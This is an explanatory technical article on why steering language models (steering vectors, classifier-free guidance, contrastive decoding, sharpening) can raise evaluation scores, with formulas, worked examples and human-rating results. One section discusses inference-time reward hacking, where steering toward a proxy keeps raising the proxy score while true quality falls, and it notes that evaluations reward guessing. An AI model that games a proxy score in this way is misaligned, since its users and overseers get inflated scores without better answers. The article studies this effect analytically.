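# Why steered model outputs can score better than unsteered ones, and what that reveals

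## What steering is, how outputs are scored, and three explanations for a higher score

Steering changes what a trained language or image model computes while it generates, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers have used it to make answers more truthful, keep text on topic and clean up generated images. Steered outputs often score higher than the same model's unsteered outputs on the same prompts. This is a little strange, because the model has learned nothing new. Explaining it requires some understanding of how a model picks its words and what a score measures.

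### From a prompt to a next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands. The network first turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a vector. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the network as a stream in which each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations. The network then compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a number called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total.

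The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against saying that a model predicts the "next best word". A separate decoding rule picks the token. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while pure sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature adjusts those probabilities by dividing every logit by a number T before the softmax. A T below 1 makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones less likely, while a T above 1 makes the probabilities more alike. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, typically 0.9 to 0.95, rescales those probabilities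 to sum to 1, and draws from that set. The set may hold one or two tokens after "The capital of France is" and a great many after "The story begins with".

Research in this field often uses two measures of predictability, entropy and perplexity. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are at a single step. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Perplexity measures how hard a finished text was for a model to predict. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the text. A perplexity of 12 means that the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 12 equally likely tokens.

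### Why the learned distribution does not give the best score

In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives as much probability as possible to the text of a huge corpus. Pure sampling is the decoding rule that reproduces the resulting distribution exactly, so one might expect it to give the best text and any push away from it to make the text worse.

Pure sampling gives rather poor text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, used GPT-2 Large to continue web pages under several decoding rules and then measured the perplexity of the results with the same model. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 and pure samples had 22.73, so the samples contained stretches to which the model assigned low probability. Greedy decoding produced text that was too predictable, with a perplexity of 1.50,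 and about 74 per cent of its passages ended in a repeating loop.

Part of the cause is what training penalises. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that training penalises an image model extremely heavily for giving almost no probability to a real training example, but much less for spreading a little probability over rubbish. A model of limited capacity therefore ends up covering everything, including regions where it had too few examples to learn well, and sampling sometimes lands there. For text, Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step. The chance of writing 500 tokens without hitting one is then 0.97 to the power 500, or about one in four million. A single bad token can spoil the rest of the text because the model conditions on it, so discarding the least probable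 tokens helps. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution.

A perfect fit to the pretraining data would not give the best score either, because pretraining rewards matching text and a score rewards something else. Text the model finds probable is typical, but it is sometimes wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that occur only once in its training data, even if those data contain no errors. A quiz counts each of those falsehoods as a failure, and it may count an honest "I don't know" as one too.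 *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream evaluations reward guessing. An intervention can therefore raise the score by shifting the model's outputs from what pretraining favors toward what the score rewards.

The puzzle is somewhat smaller for the assistants most people use, because post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has already shifted them away from the corpus. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that post-training made short stories from one 7-billion-parameter model family 7 to 9 per cent less surprising per token to an outside model, and those from another 24 to 25 per cent less surprising.

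### Where to intervene, and what counts as a score

An intervention on activations multiplies a fixed vector, called the steering vector, by a number that sets the steering strength, and adds the result to the vectors inside the network. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this form alongside small changes to the weights. An intervention on output probabilities changes the logits before the decoding rule applies. Classifier-free guidance, for example, exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapted it from image models to text. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that picks tokens that a large model rates as much more likely than a small one does. Temperature and nucleus sampling also reshape the output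 probabilities, but they count as part of the decoding rule, which every experiment has to set.

The most direct scoring method is to have people read two outputs for the same prompt and pick one, perhaps for fluency or coherence. Developers train a preference model on many such choices to predict which output people would prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines whether these models rely too heavily on surface features in that training data. Researchers can also ask a language model, called an LLM judge, which output is better. Nik Khah and Bahreini list known biases of such judges, including higher scores for longer answers, answers in a certain position, and text that is easy for the judge to predict. Accuracy depends least on taste because a program compares the answer with a known one or runs the generated code against tests.

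A variant of accuracy, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually draw more than k answers per problem, say n, count the c correct ones, and estimate the chance of success as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that a simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − p)^k with p as the observed success rate, is too low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 15 of 200 samples are correct, so pass@1 is 7.5 per cent, pass@10 is above 50 per cent, and pass@100 is almost 100 per cent. At large k, then, pass@k depends mainly on whether the model produces any correct answers, and hardly on how often it does.

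### Three explanations and their predictions

The latent-capability explanation is that the model already has information or skill that its ordinary outputs don't show, and steering brings it out. Li and colleagues measured a gap that motivates this view. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model LLaMA, a simple classifier reading the activations distinguished true answers from false ones far more reliably than the model gave true answers. The gap is only suggestive, because a classifier trained on labelled answers can find information that the model doesn't use when it writes.

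Steering may also raise scores by shifting outputs towards whatever raters happen to favour, such as length, a confident tone or familiar phrasing, without making the answers any better at the task.

Steered outputs may also score higher because they vary less. If a model's outputs range from good to dreadful, anything that narrows the range and removes the dreadful ones will raise the average. Raters who see one output at a time cannot notice the loss of variety. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) reports that lowering a headline-writing model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised its quality score, based on human judgements alone, from 0.58 to 0.92, while its diversity score fell from 0.95 to 0.34. Image researchers openly accepted the same trade-off. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) reports that stronger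 guidance lowers variety and raises the fidelity of individual samples.

These explanations predict different results on four tests. One test, the placebo control, keeps the form and size of an intervention but removes its supposed active part, for example by replacing a steering vector with a random direction of the same length.

| Explanation | Accuracy | pass@k at large k | Placebo control | Change of rater |
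|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent capability | Rises, even against greedy decoding | Steered model stays level or ahead | No gain | Gain survives |
| Rater preference | Flat or lower | No systematic change | Gain only if the placebo happens to produce the favoured features | Gain shrinks or reverses when the new rater has other tastes |
| Reduced variety | Rises against sampling, little or not at all against greedy decoding | Steered model falls behind | Gain returns if the placebo narrows the outputs as much | Gain survives for single outputs, disappears when raters judge the variety of a whole set |

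Some of these cells, such as those for pass@k, are less decisive than they look. If a right answer already appears in one unsteered sample out of a hundred, steering may make it common, and the two models' scores will then converge as k grows. Mild sharpening, a small shift of probability towards outputs the model already rates as likely, produces the same pattern. Only the extremes are clear. If the unsteered model overtakes at large k, steering has removed right answers along with wrong ones. A steered model that keeps its lead however large k gets is producing answers that ordinary sampling almost never reaches.

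The placebo control has a similar weakness. If steering in a random direction brings no gain, that is evidence against the idea that any disturbance would raise the score. But it doesn't distinguish latent capability from rater preference, because a random direction is unlikely to bring out a latent capability or produce a style that raters like. Testing reduced variety requires a control matched on entropy, and the easiest one is the unsteered model at a lower temperature. Changing the rater also has a practical problem when the raters are judging variety. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers who rated whole sets of responses for variety marked varied sets down when the quality was low, until the instructions told them to ignore quality.

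All three explanations can be true of one intervention. A single steering vector could bring out a correct answer, phrase it in a tone that an LLM judge scores highly, and suppress odd outputs. Sanchez and colleagues report that the same guidance produced higher benchmark scores and lower entropy. How much each explanation contributes may also change with steering strength. Xu and colleagues find that as they increase the strength from zero, the pull towards the target concept grows, while the text becomes less coherent and useful. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of any given gain each explanation accounts for.

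### "Unsteered" is not one baseline

The unsteered model's score depends on the decoding rule. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares seven models under greedy decoding and under pure sampling at temperature 1.0, with sampling scores averaged over up to 128 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 83.5 with greedy decoding and 72.0 with sampling. On the programming test HumanEval, it scored 67.7 with greedy decoding and 48.2 with sampling. If a steering method brought the model's GSM8K score to 80, that would be 8 points above the sampling score but 3.5 points below the greedy one.

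Which decoding rule scores higher also varies. On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares open-ended answers, sampling beat greedy decoding for six of the seven models, though mostly by a point or less. On Arena-Hard, another judged test, changing the rule reversed the ranking of two models. Qwen2-7B-Instruct beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding but lost 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling.

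Greedy decoding can score better than sampling without reasoning correctly, as in one of the GSM8K problems that Song and colleagues print. A boy pays $60 for ten karate classes and wants to know how many he can miss while keeping the cost per class attended at $10 or less. Greedy decoding gives the right answer, four, while 89 per cent of the samples are wrong. But it gets four by subtracting a price of six dollars from ten classes. The correct reasoning is that he must attend six classes, so he can miss four. An accuracy score counts the greedy answer as correct because it checks only the final number.

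For reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, greedy decoding can be a weaker baseline than sampling. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested such models on competition mathematics problems. The small model OpenThinker3-1.5B fell into repetition in 30 per cent of its greedy responses, against 4 per cent for the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Providers therefore usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes. An intervention that only broke such loops would score much higher than greedy decoding, but so would a higher temperature.

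Stronger models' scores seem to depend less on decoding settings. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test of writing code that builds three-dimensional objects, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash scored about the same at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1.0, while the smaller Flash Lite's score peaked sharply at 0.7. Much of the steering literature uses small open models, where the choice of decoding rule alone can change a score by ten points or more. A comparison on such a model needs to use the same decoding rule for the steered and unsteered versions, and preferably also include the unsteered model at its own best setting.

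## Why theory predicts that an intervention can raise a score

Classifier-free guidance, contrastive decoding, steering vectors and sharpening all change a model's probabilities in nearly the same way. Each multiplies the probability of an output by a factor that depends on some quantity the method promotes, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This is enough to work out when a score will rise.

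### One formula for four methods

Write p(y) for the probability that the unsteered model gives to an output y, which may be a single token or a whole text. Write t(y) for the quantity that the intervention promotes, and β for how hard it pushes. The steered probability is then

q(y) = p(y) · exp(β t(y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(β t(y)) over all possible outputs. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β grows, outputs with a high t gain probability at the expense of the rest. Tilting is also efficient. As Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out, it is the solution to the problem of raising the average of t while paying a penalty for moving away from the original distribution. (The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution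 is from another.)

For classifier-free guidance, Sanchez and colleagues set the new log-probability of a token w, up to a constant, to

log p(w) + γ [log p(w | prompt) − log p(w)],

where p(w) is the probability without the prompt and γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 1 this is just the ordinary model with its prompt, which is the unsteered baseline. Rearranging the formula gives p(w | prompt) multiplied by the ratio p(w | prompt) / p(w) raised to the power γ − 1. So t is the logarithm of that ratio, and β is γ − 1. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is high for tokens that would be good evidence of the prompt to someone who saw only the continuation. Sanchez and colleagues promote it because they expect a good continuation to be closely related to its prompt.

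Contrastive decoding scores each token by the log of the strong model's probability divided by the weak model's, and searches for the text with the highest total. Choosing the token with the highest t is equivalent to tilting with an infinite β. At that extreme the strong model's own probabilities no longer matter, so the method needs a plausibility constraint to restore their influence. The constraint keeps a token only if the strong model gives it at least a set fraction, usually one tenth, of the probability it gives its top token.

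Li and colleagues, who introduced contrastive decoding, chose this ratio because repetition and topic drift are more common in small models than in large ones. But the weak model has to fail in the same ways as the strong one. Li and colleagues report that an n-gram model, which predicts words from counts of short word sequences, works poorly as the weak model because it makes too many other kinds of errors.

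The algebra is simple if a researcher adds the steering vector v after the last layer. Each token w has a stored vector u(w), and its logit is u(w)·h, the dot product (the sum of entry-by-entry products) of u(w) and the final activation vector h. Adding βv to h, where β is the steering strength, changes the logit by β u(w)·v. The softmax turns this change into a factor of exp(β u(w)·v) on the token's probability. Here t(w) is u(w)·v, which measures how well the token's stored vector lines up with the steering direction.

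Researchers usually add the vector at a middle layer, where the formula is only approximate. The later layers transform the shifted activations, and a normalisation step rescales the final vector before the model compares it with the stored ones. The effect of a fixed vector therefore depends on the current activations and on the later layers, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes.

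Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model without normalisation or later layers, in which the tilting formula is exact. Their steering vector is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that don't. In that model, t(w) is the average log-probability of w after texts that express the concept minus its average log-probability after texts that don't. This is very close to the quantity that classifier-free guidance promotes.

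The power distribution gives each whole text a probability proportional to p^α, where p is the text's original probability. An α above 1 sharpens the distribution. Since p^α = p · exp((α − 1) log p), the promoted quantity is log p and β is α − 1. Lowering the temperature to T = 1/α applies the same power to each next-token distribution separately, which has a different effect on whole texts.

| Method | Starting probabilities | Promoted quantity t | Strength β |
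|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | Next token, with the prompt | Log of the token's probability with the prompt divided by its probability without | γ − 1 |
| Contrastive decoding | Next token, strong model, after the plausibility constraint | Log of the strong model's probability divided by the weak model's | Infinite |
| Steering vector (last layer, no normalisation) | Next token, unsteered model | Dot product of the token's stored vector and the steering vector | Steering strength |
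| Power distribution | Whole text | Log of the text's own probability | α − 1 |

### A score rises when it goes along with t

Suppose a rater gives each output y a score f(y). The average score of the steered model is the sum of f(y) · p(y) · exp(β t(y)) over all outputs, divided by Z. Both the sum and Z depend on β, so the quotient rule gives two terms for the rate of change:

d/dβ E[f] = E[f t] − E[f] E[t] = Cov(f, t).

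E is the average over the steered model's outputs at the current steering strength. Cov, the covariance, is positive when outputs with above-average t tend to have above-average scores, and negative when their scores tend to be below average. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses this identity to analyse the effects of biased human feedback.

The identity holds for any score and any t. If t tends to be higher for correct answers, accuracy rises. If t tends to be higher for answers with a surface trait that a rater likes, that rater's scores rise whatever happens to accuracy. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are long, and 30 per cent of the long answers and 50 per cent of the short ones are correct. An intervention promotes length, with t equal to 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones. At β = 1, the share of long answers rises from 40 to 64 per cent. A rater who simply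 prefers long answers sees a large improvement, while accuracy falls from 42 to 37 per cent.

When f and t are the same quantity, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) uses this to show that the average of the promoted quantity never falls as strength increases. So if researchers steer a model towards joyful text and then score how joyful the text is, a higher score shows little more than that the steering worked as designed.

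The identity describes a small change in strength. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version for any finite β, in which the total gain is the covariance, among unsteered outputs, between the score and the weight exp(β t)/Z. In principle, a researcher could therefore predict the gain without steering, by scoring a batch of unsteered outputs and reweighting them. This would work best at low strength, because at high strength a few outputs carry nearly all the weight.

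Middle-layer steering isn't an exact tilt, but the identity still holds locally if we replace t with the rate at which each output's log-probability changes as the strength increases. That rate can change with strength, so a direction that raises the score at low strength may lower it at higher strength.

The identity also helps show how much of a gain each explanation accounts for. If a score is a sum of parts, say one for correctness and one for tone, then its covariance with t is the sum of their covariances with t. Each part contributes its own share of the gain, and the shares can have opposite signs. Sharpening, where t is log-probability, raises the average score if likelier outputs tend to score higher. One way it can do this is by removing rare bad outputs.

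### Promoting correctness itself

An ideal intervention would promote correctness directly, with t equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) works out this case while developing a training method. If the unsteered model succeeds with probability p, tilting adds β to the log-odds of success, log[p/(1 − p)]. At β = 1, a success rate of 10 per cent becomes 23 per cent, and one of 50 per cent becomes 73 per cent. A success rate of zero stays at zero however large β is.

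Sargood and colleagues note that every tilt gives zero probability to whatever the original model rules out. But a language model's softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the limit in that last case is one of degree. A correct answer with a probability of one in a million needs a β of about 14 to reach even odds. The same formula applies to an answer with a probability of one in ten, and whether the rarer answer counts as a latent capability depends partly on the probability threshold one chooses.

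Real methods can't use correctness itself as t, so they promote a proxy, whose covariance with quality can change sign as the outputs shift. Gaikwad's analysis covers the case where the proxy score keeps rising with β while the true value levels off or falls. Khalaf and colleagues list four possibilities as strength increases: true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem allows at most one turning point, which seems too strict, because average quality can turn several times if true quality goes up and down several times as the proxy increases. Still, we should expect quality to rise and then fall when a proxy is roughly right for ordinary outputs and wrong for extreme ones.

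### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for an enthusiastic restaurant review, and the model has written "The food was". For simplicity, suppose only three next words are possible. The table gives their probabilities without the prompt, with it, and after two interventions: guidance at a scale of 1.5, and sharpening with an exponent of 1.5.

| Next word | Without the prompt | With the prompt (unsteered) | Guidance | Sharpening |
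|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| superb | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Guidance uses the ratio of each word's probability with the prompt to its probability without it. The prompt makes "superb" three times as likely, while the ratios for "good" and "fine" are 0.83 and 0.67. A guidance scale of 1.5 means a β of 0.5, so guidance multiplies each prompted probability by the square root of its ratio. This gives 0.456 for "good", 0.520 for "superb" and 0.163 for "fine". Dividing by their total, 1.139, gives the probabilities in the table. Sharpening raises the prompted probabilities to the power 1.5, which gives 0.354, 0.164 and 0.089 in the same order, and then divides them by their total, 0.607.

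Raters can disagree about whether the same interventions improve the same model. A rater who likes "superb" will find that guidance helps and sharpening hurts. One who likes "good" will find the reverse, and one who likes "fine" will think that both made the model worse.

The covariance identity predicts these results from the unsteered probabilities. For the rater who likes "superb", let f be 1 for that word and 0 for the others. Its covariance with guidance's t is 0.28, so a β of 0.5 should add about 0.14, and the actual gain is 0.16. For the rater who likes "good", the covariance is −0.17, which predicts a loss of 0.08, and the actual loss is 0.10. The predictions are slightly off because the covariance changes as β increases from 0 to 0.5.

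The two interventions differ more under greedy decoding. Sharpening never changes which word is most probable, so a greedy decoder writes "good" at every exponent and its score cannot change. With guidance, "superb" overtakes "good" once the scale passes about 1.4, and the greedy decoder writes "superb" instead. A gain over greedy decoding is therefore hard to explain by token-level sharpening alone.

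Entropy is another reason not to treat the interventions alike. Guidance lowers it from 1.03 to 1.00, while sharpening lowers it to 0.95, so the fan of "superb" gets a sizeable gain from guidance with very little loss of variety. With other numbers, guidance could narrow the choice much more, and how much it does so in real models would have to be measured.

### What the plausibility constraint prevents

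A ratio of two probabilities can be large even when both are tiny. This especially affects contrastive decoding, which scores continuations only by that ratio. Li and colleagues give the example of a passage that has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The strong model gives much of its probability to repeating those words and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". But the weak model gives "1961" a far lower probability, so contrastive decoding scores it well above the repetitions.

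However, the same ratio would favour the token "NetMessage" even more, although this computer jargon has no place in the sentence. The strong model gives it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the weak model gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, a ratio of nearly 40,000. The resulting contrast of 10.6 is the highest of all, well above that of "1961". Probabilities this small are mostly noise, because nothing in training pushed either model to estimate them accurately.

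At the usual setting of one tenth, the constraint removes "NetMessage". It would keep the token only if the strong model's top token had a probability below 3 × 10⁻⁸, which cannot happen with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The constraint always keeps "1961", which has a probability of 0.1, because no other token can then have more than 0.9 and the cut-off can be at most 0.09.

Li and colleagues also describe the opposite failure. Their model splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the contrast for "orn" is only 0.0006, and many nonsensical continuations score higher. But the strong model is so confident that only "orn" passes the cut-off, so the method picks it despite its low contrast.

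Milder interventions run less risk of this kind. Suppose the same contrast were used to tilt the strong model's probabilities, without the constraint. At β = 0.5, "NetMessage" would have a harmless weight of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ before rescaling. At β = 2, its weight would be about 4, more than any token could have if both models gave it the same probability. Guidance has the same weakness at high scales because it also relies on a ratio. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), a study of how well models follow developers' standing instructions, therefore adds a plausibility threshold to classifier-free guidance. It acknowledges that the threshold departs from the method's probabilistic justification, but finds that it works well in practice.

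### Reweighting tokens is not reweighting texts

Raters usually score whole texts, while guidance and temperature act on one token at a time. Multiplying each token's probability by exp(β t) has a different effect from multiplying the whole text's probability by exp of β times the summed t. The token-by-token method rescales at every step, dividing by a Z that depends on the text so far, so different texts end up with different divisors. Reweighting whole texts uses a single Z for all of them.

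When Sanchez and colleagues derive guidance for language models, they leave out the divisors and treat the product of the guided token probabilities as proportional to the guided probability of the whole text. *Cola2* (2026), which describes a language model that uses guidance in two places, notes that reweighting tokens does not guarantee this for the complete output.

Guidance in image generation also works differently from its usual description. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise in many small steps, with guidance at each one. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed that, for two standard sampling procedures, the finished images do not follow the tilted distribution that the guidance formula suggests. They describe guidance as alternating between removing noise and sharpening.

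In the simplest example, two ways of sharpening a model's distribution with the same exponent move its most likely text in opposite directions. Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens, with a probability of 0.44 for "ab" and 0.28 each for "ba" and "bb". The power distribution with α = 2 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises "ab" to 55 per cent. Sampling at the matching temperature of 0.5 instead squares and rescales the probabilities of each token. The first token is "a" with probability 0.44 and "b" with probability 0.56, so "a" falls to 38 per cent. Since "b" always follows "a", "ab" also falls to 38 per cent.

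Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used a similar example to prove that low-temperature sampling is not the same as sampling from the power distribution. The power distribution weighs a first token by raising the probability of each complete text starting with that token to the power α, then adding the results. Low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first, then raises the sum to the power α. Compared with low-temperature sampling, the power distribution therefore favours tokens with a few very likely continuations over tokens with many less likely ones.

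Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that the low-temperature and power distributions can have almost no overlap, even for two-token texts. Suppose one opening has a probability of 10 per cent and a single possible ending, while another has a probability of 90 per cent, spread evenly over 10,000 endings. With α = 2, low temperature gives the single-ending opening a probability of about 1 per cent, while the power distribution gives it about 99 per cent.

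Karan and Du argue that the power distribution's preference suits reasoning, where one plausible but wrong early token can commit the model to a bad line of argument. But the distribution weights exact strings rather than meanings, so if those 10,000 endings were all different wordings of the same correct answer, it would nearly eliminate that answer. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether power sampling helps, though it did raise scores on several reasoning tests.

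Reweighting whole texts is difficult in practice because it requires looking ahead. Khalaf and colleagues show that choosing even one token correctly requires a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Karan and Du avoid this sum by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their sampler takes a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the two versions' relative probabilities. The unknown Z cancels out of the comparison. With enough repetitions, the drafts follow the power distribution. Zhou and colleagues instead rewrite from points where the model's uncertainty has just jumped, because they argue that rewriting from random positions mostly changes details.

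The covariance identity also applies to methods that work token by token, but t has to be defined differently for the whole text. It is the sum, over all steps, of the chosen token's t minus the average t among the candidates at that step. A high t shared by every candidate at a step therefore adds nothing to the total. This matters for predicting scores because a method can favour the better token at every step and still lower the average quality of the finished texts.

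### What happens as strength increases

Under tilting, the probability of an output y changes with β at the rate q(y) · (t(y) − E[t]). An output gains probability only while its t is above the current average, and that average keeps rising as β increases. Most outputs that gain probability at first therefore lose it later to outputs with a higher t.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which every token belongs to one concept and the model has learned its training data perfectly. As steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then declines. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, so for a range of strengths the model favours the concept while probability is still spread over many tokens. Beyond that range, probability concentrates on the few tokens with the highest t.

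Taimeskhanov and colleagues also study how steering affects cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on texts from the training data. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so any steering raises it. When β is near zero, the increase is half the variance of t, averaged over contexts, times β squared. They conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance. That is right for cross-entropy, but raters' scores need not fall when cross-entropy rises.

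Together with the covariance identity, the result suggests why mild steering can raise a score while barely increasing cross-entropy. At low strength, a score changes in proportion to β, while cross-entropy grows with β². Halving the strength halves the gain in score but cuts the increase in cross-entropy to a quarter. If a score has any positive covariance with t, the gain will be large compared with the increase in cross-entropy at some low enough strength. This argument assumes perfect training, which no real model has, but the pattern seems to hold reasonably well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text and found the same U-shape around zero in every model they tested.

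The researchers tested eleven language models and twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics. The bumps appeared across models and concepts, and the share of responses that an LLM judge rated as expressing the concept mostly rose along an S-shaped curve. In some exceptions, a strongly steered model produced strings of punctuation. The simplified theory predicted which tokens would dominate when the researchers steered the final layer, as expected from the algebra, but not when they steered middle layers.

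In a real transformer, the network design behind these models, very strong steering eventually makes the prompt irrelevant. The final normalisation step rescales the activation vector to a standard size, so as the added vector grows, the part computed from the prompt shrinks towards zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector and the stored token vectors. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words for the joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". At that extreme, the average score depends only on how much raters like the same few words in reply to every prompt.

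## Blind comparisons by human readers

By the covariance identity, steering raises a score when the score correlates positively with whatever the method promotes. With human raters, what the score measures depends on the question researchers ask. In blind studies, readers don't know which method produced each text. Some choose between two outputs for the same prompt, while others rate outputs one at a time. Researchers have rarely asked them simply which output is better, so we have to interpret each result in light of the question asked.

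### Contrastive decoding against sampling

When Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2022, they hired readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Sixty people took a qualifying round, and the roughly 20 who passed read the first 32 words of a news article, Wikipedia article or story, followed by two continuations of up to 256 tokens. For each pair, they chose the more fluent continuation and the one that stayed more on topic, or marked the two as similar. The strong models were GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B, text predictors without post-training. The baseline was nucleus sampling from the same strong model, with p at 0.95.

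On average, readers preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence, but only 1.4 times as often for fluency. The table gives the percentage of votes for each method, and the remaining votes were for "similar".

| Text and strong model | Coherence: contrastive / nucleus | Fluency: contrastive / nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GPT-2 XL | 71.4 / 20.2 | 54.8 / 36.9 |
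| Wikipedia, OPT-13B | 55.6 / 24.2 | 41.9 / 38.4 |
| News, GPT-2 XL | 70.8 / 25.0 | 58.3 / 29.7 |
| News, OPT-13B | 58.5 / 19.5 | 51.8 / 35.9 |
| Stories, GPT-2 XL | 63.6 / 31.8 | 40.4 / 49.0 |
| Stories, OPT-13B | 61.6 / 28.3 | 44.9 / 25.8 |

Nucleus sampling won one comparison, on the fluency of GPT-2 XL's stories, and nearly tied on the fluency of OPT-13B's Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues also tested whether contrastive decoding got significantly more votes than the other two answers combined, a strict standard. It did in five of the six coherence comparisons but only one of the six fluency comparisons (news from GPT-2 XL). Contrastive decoding had a larger lead over typical decoding, a sampling rule that produces very varied wording, with ratios of 6.4 for coherence and 3.5 for fluency.

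This pattern makes sense if the method mainly prevents topic drift. One of the printed examples starts from a sentence about a 1991 Sonic the Hedgehog game. The nucleus continuation switches to an email header and then to remarks about somebody's singing career. The contrastive continuation stays on the game, but calls it an expansion pack released in 1992 for Sonic CD, which did not come out until 1993. Readers judging grammar and topic have no reason to penalize this error, so their votes are weak evidence of whether the method brings out knowledge.

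Contrastive decoding also uses beam search, which keeps the five best partial continuations at each step, whereas nucleus sampling draws tokens at random. Some of the gain might therefore come from removing the randomness. To check, Li and colleagues made a version that samples from the contrastive scores instead of searching. With GPT-2 XL, readers preferred the search version by 53.5 to 42.4 per cent for coherence and by 43.4 to 23.2 per cent for fluency. Random sampling does seem to make the text worse, as the reduced-variety explanation predicts. The readers never saw greedy text from the strong model alone, though it loops so badly that it would probably have lost.

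### Where people and MAUVE disagreed

Li and colleagues also scored the texts with MAUVE, an automatic metric that compares a set of generated texts with a set of human-written ones. A language model turns each text into a vector, and the metric groups similar vectors and measures how differently the two sets are spread over the groups. A score near 1 means the sets are spread almost alike, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. For GPT-2 XL, contrastive decoding scored 0.92 to 0.94, nucleus sampling 0.87 to 0.91 and greedy decoding at most 0.14. The readers also put contrastive decoding ahead of nucleus sampling.

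In a follow-up study, human readers preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared the two methods. Contrastive search, unlike contrastive decoding, needs no weak model. At each step, it takes the five or six most probable tokens and weighs each one's probability against a penalty for resembling tokens already in the text. Four native speakers read pairs of GPT-2 XL continuations for 150 prompts and chose the one that seemed more likely to have been written by a human, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness. Depending on the kind of text, contrastive search received 65.0 to 68.5 per cent of the votes and contrastive decoding received 29.5 to 33.0 per cent.

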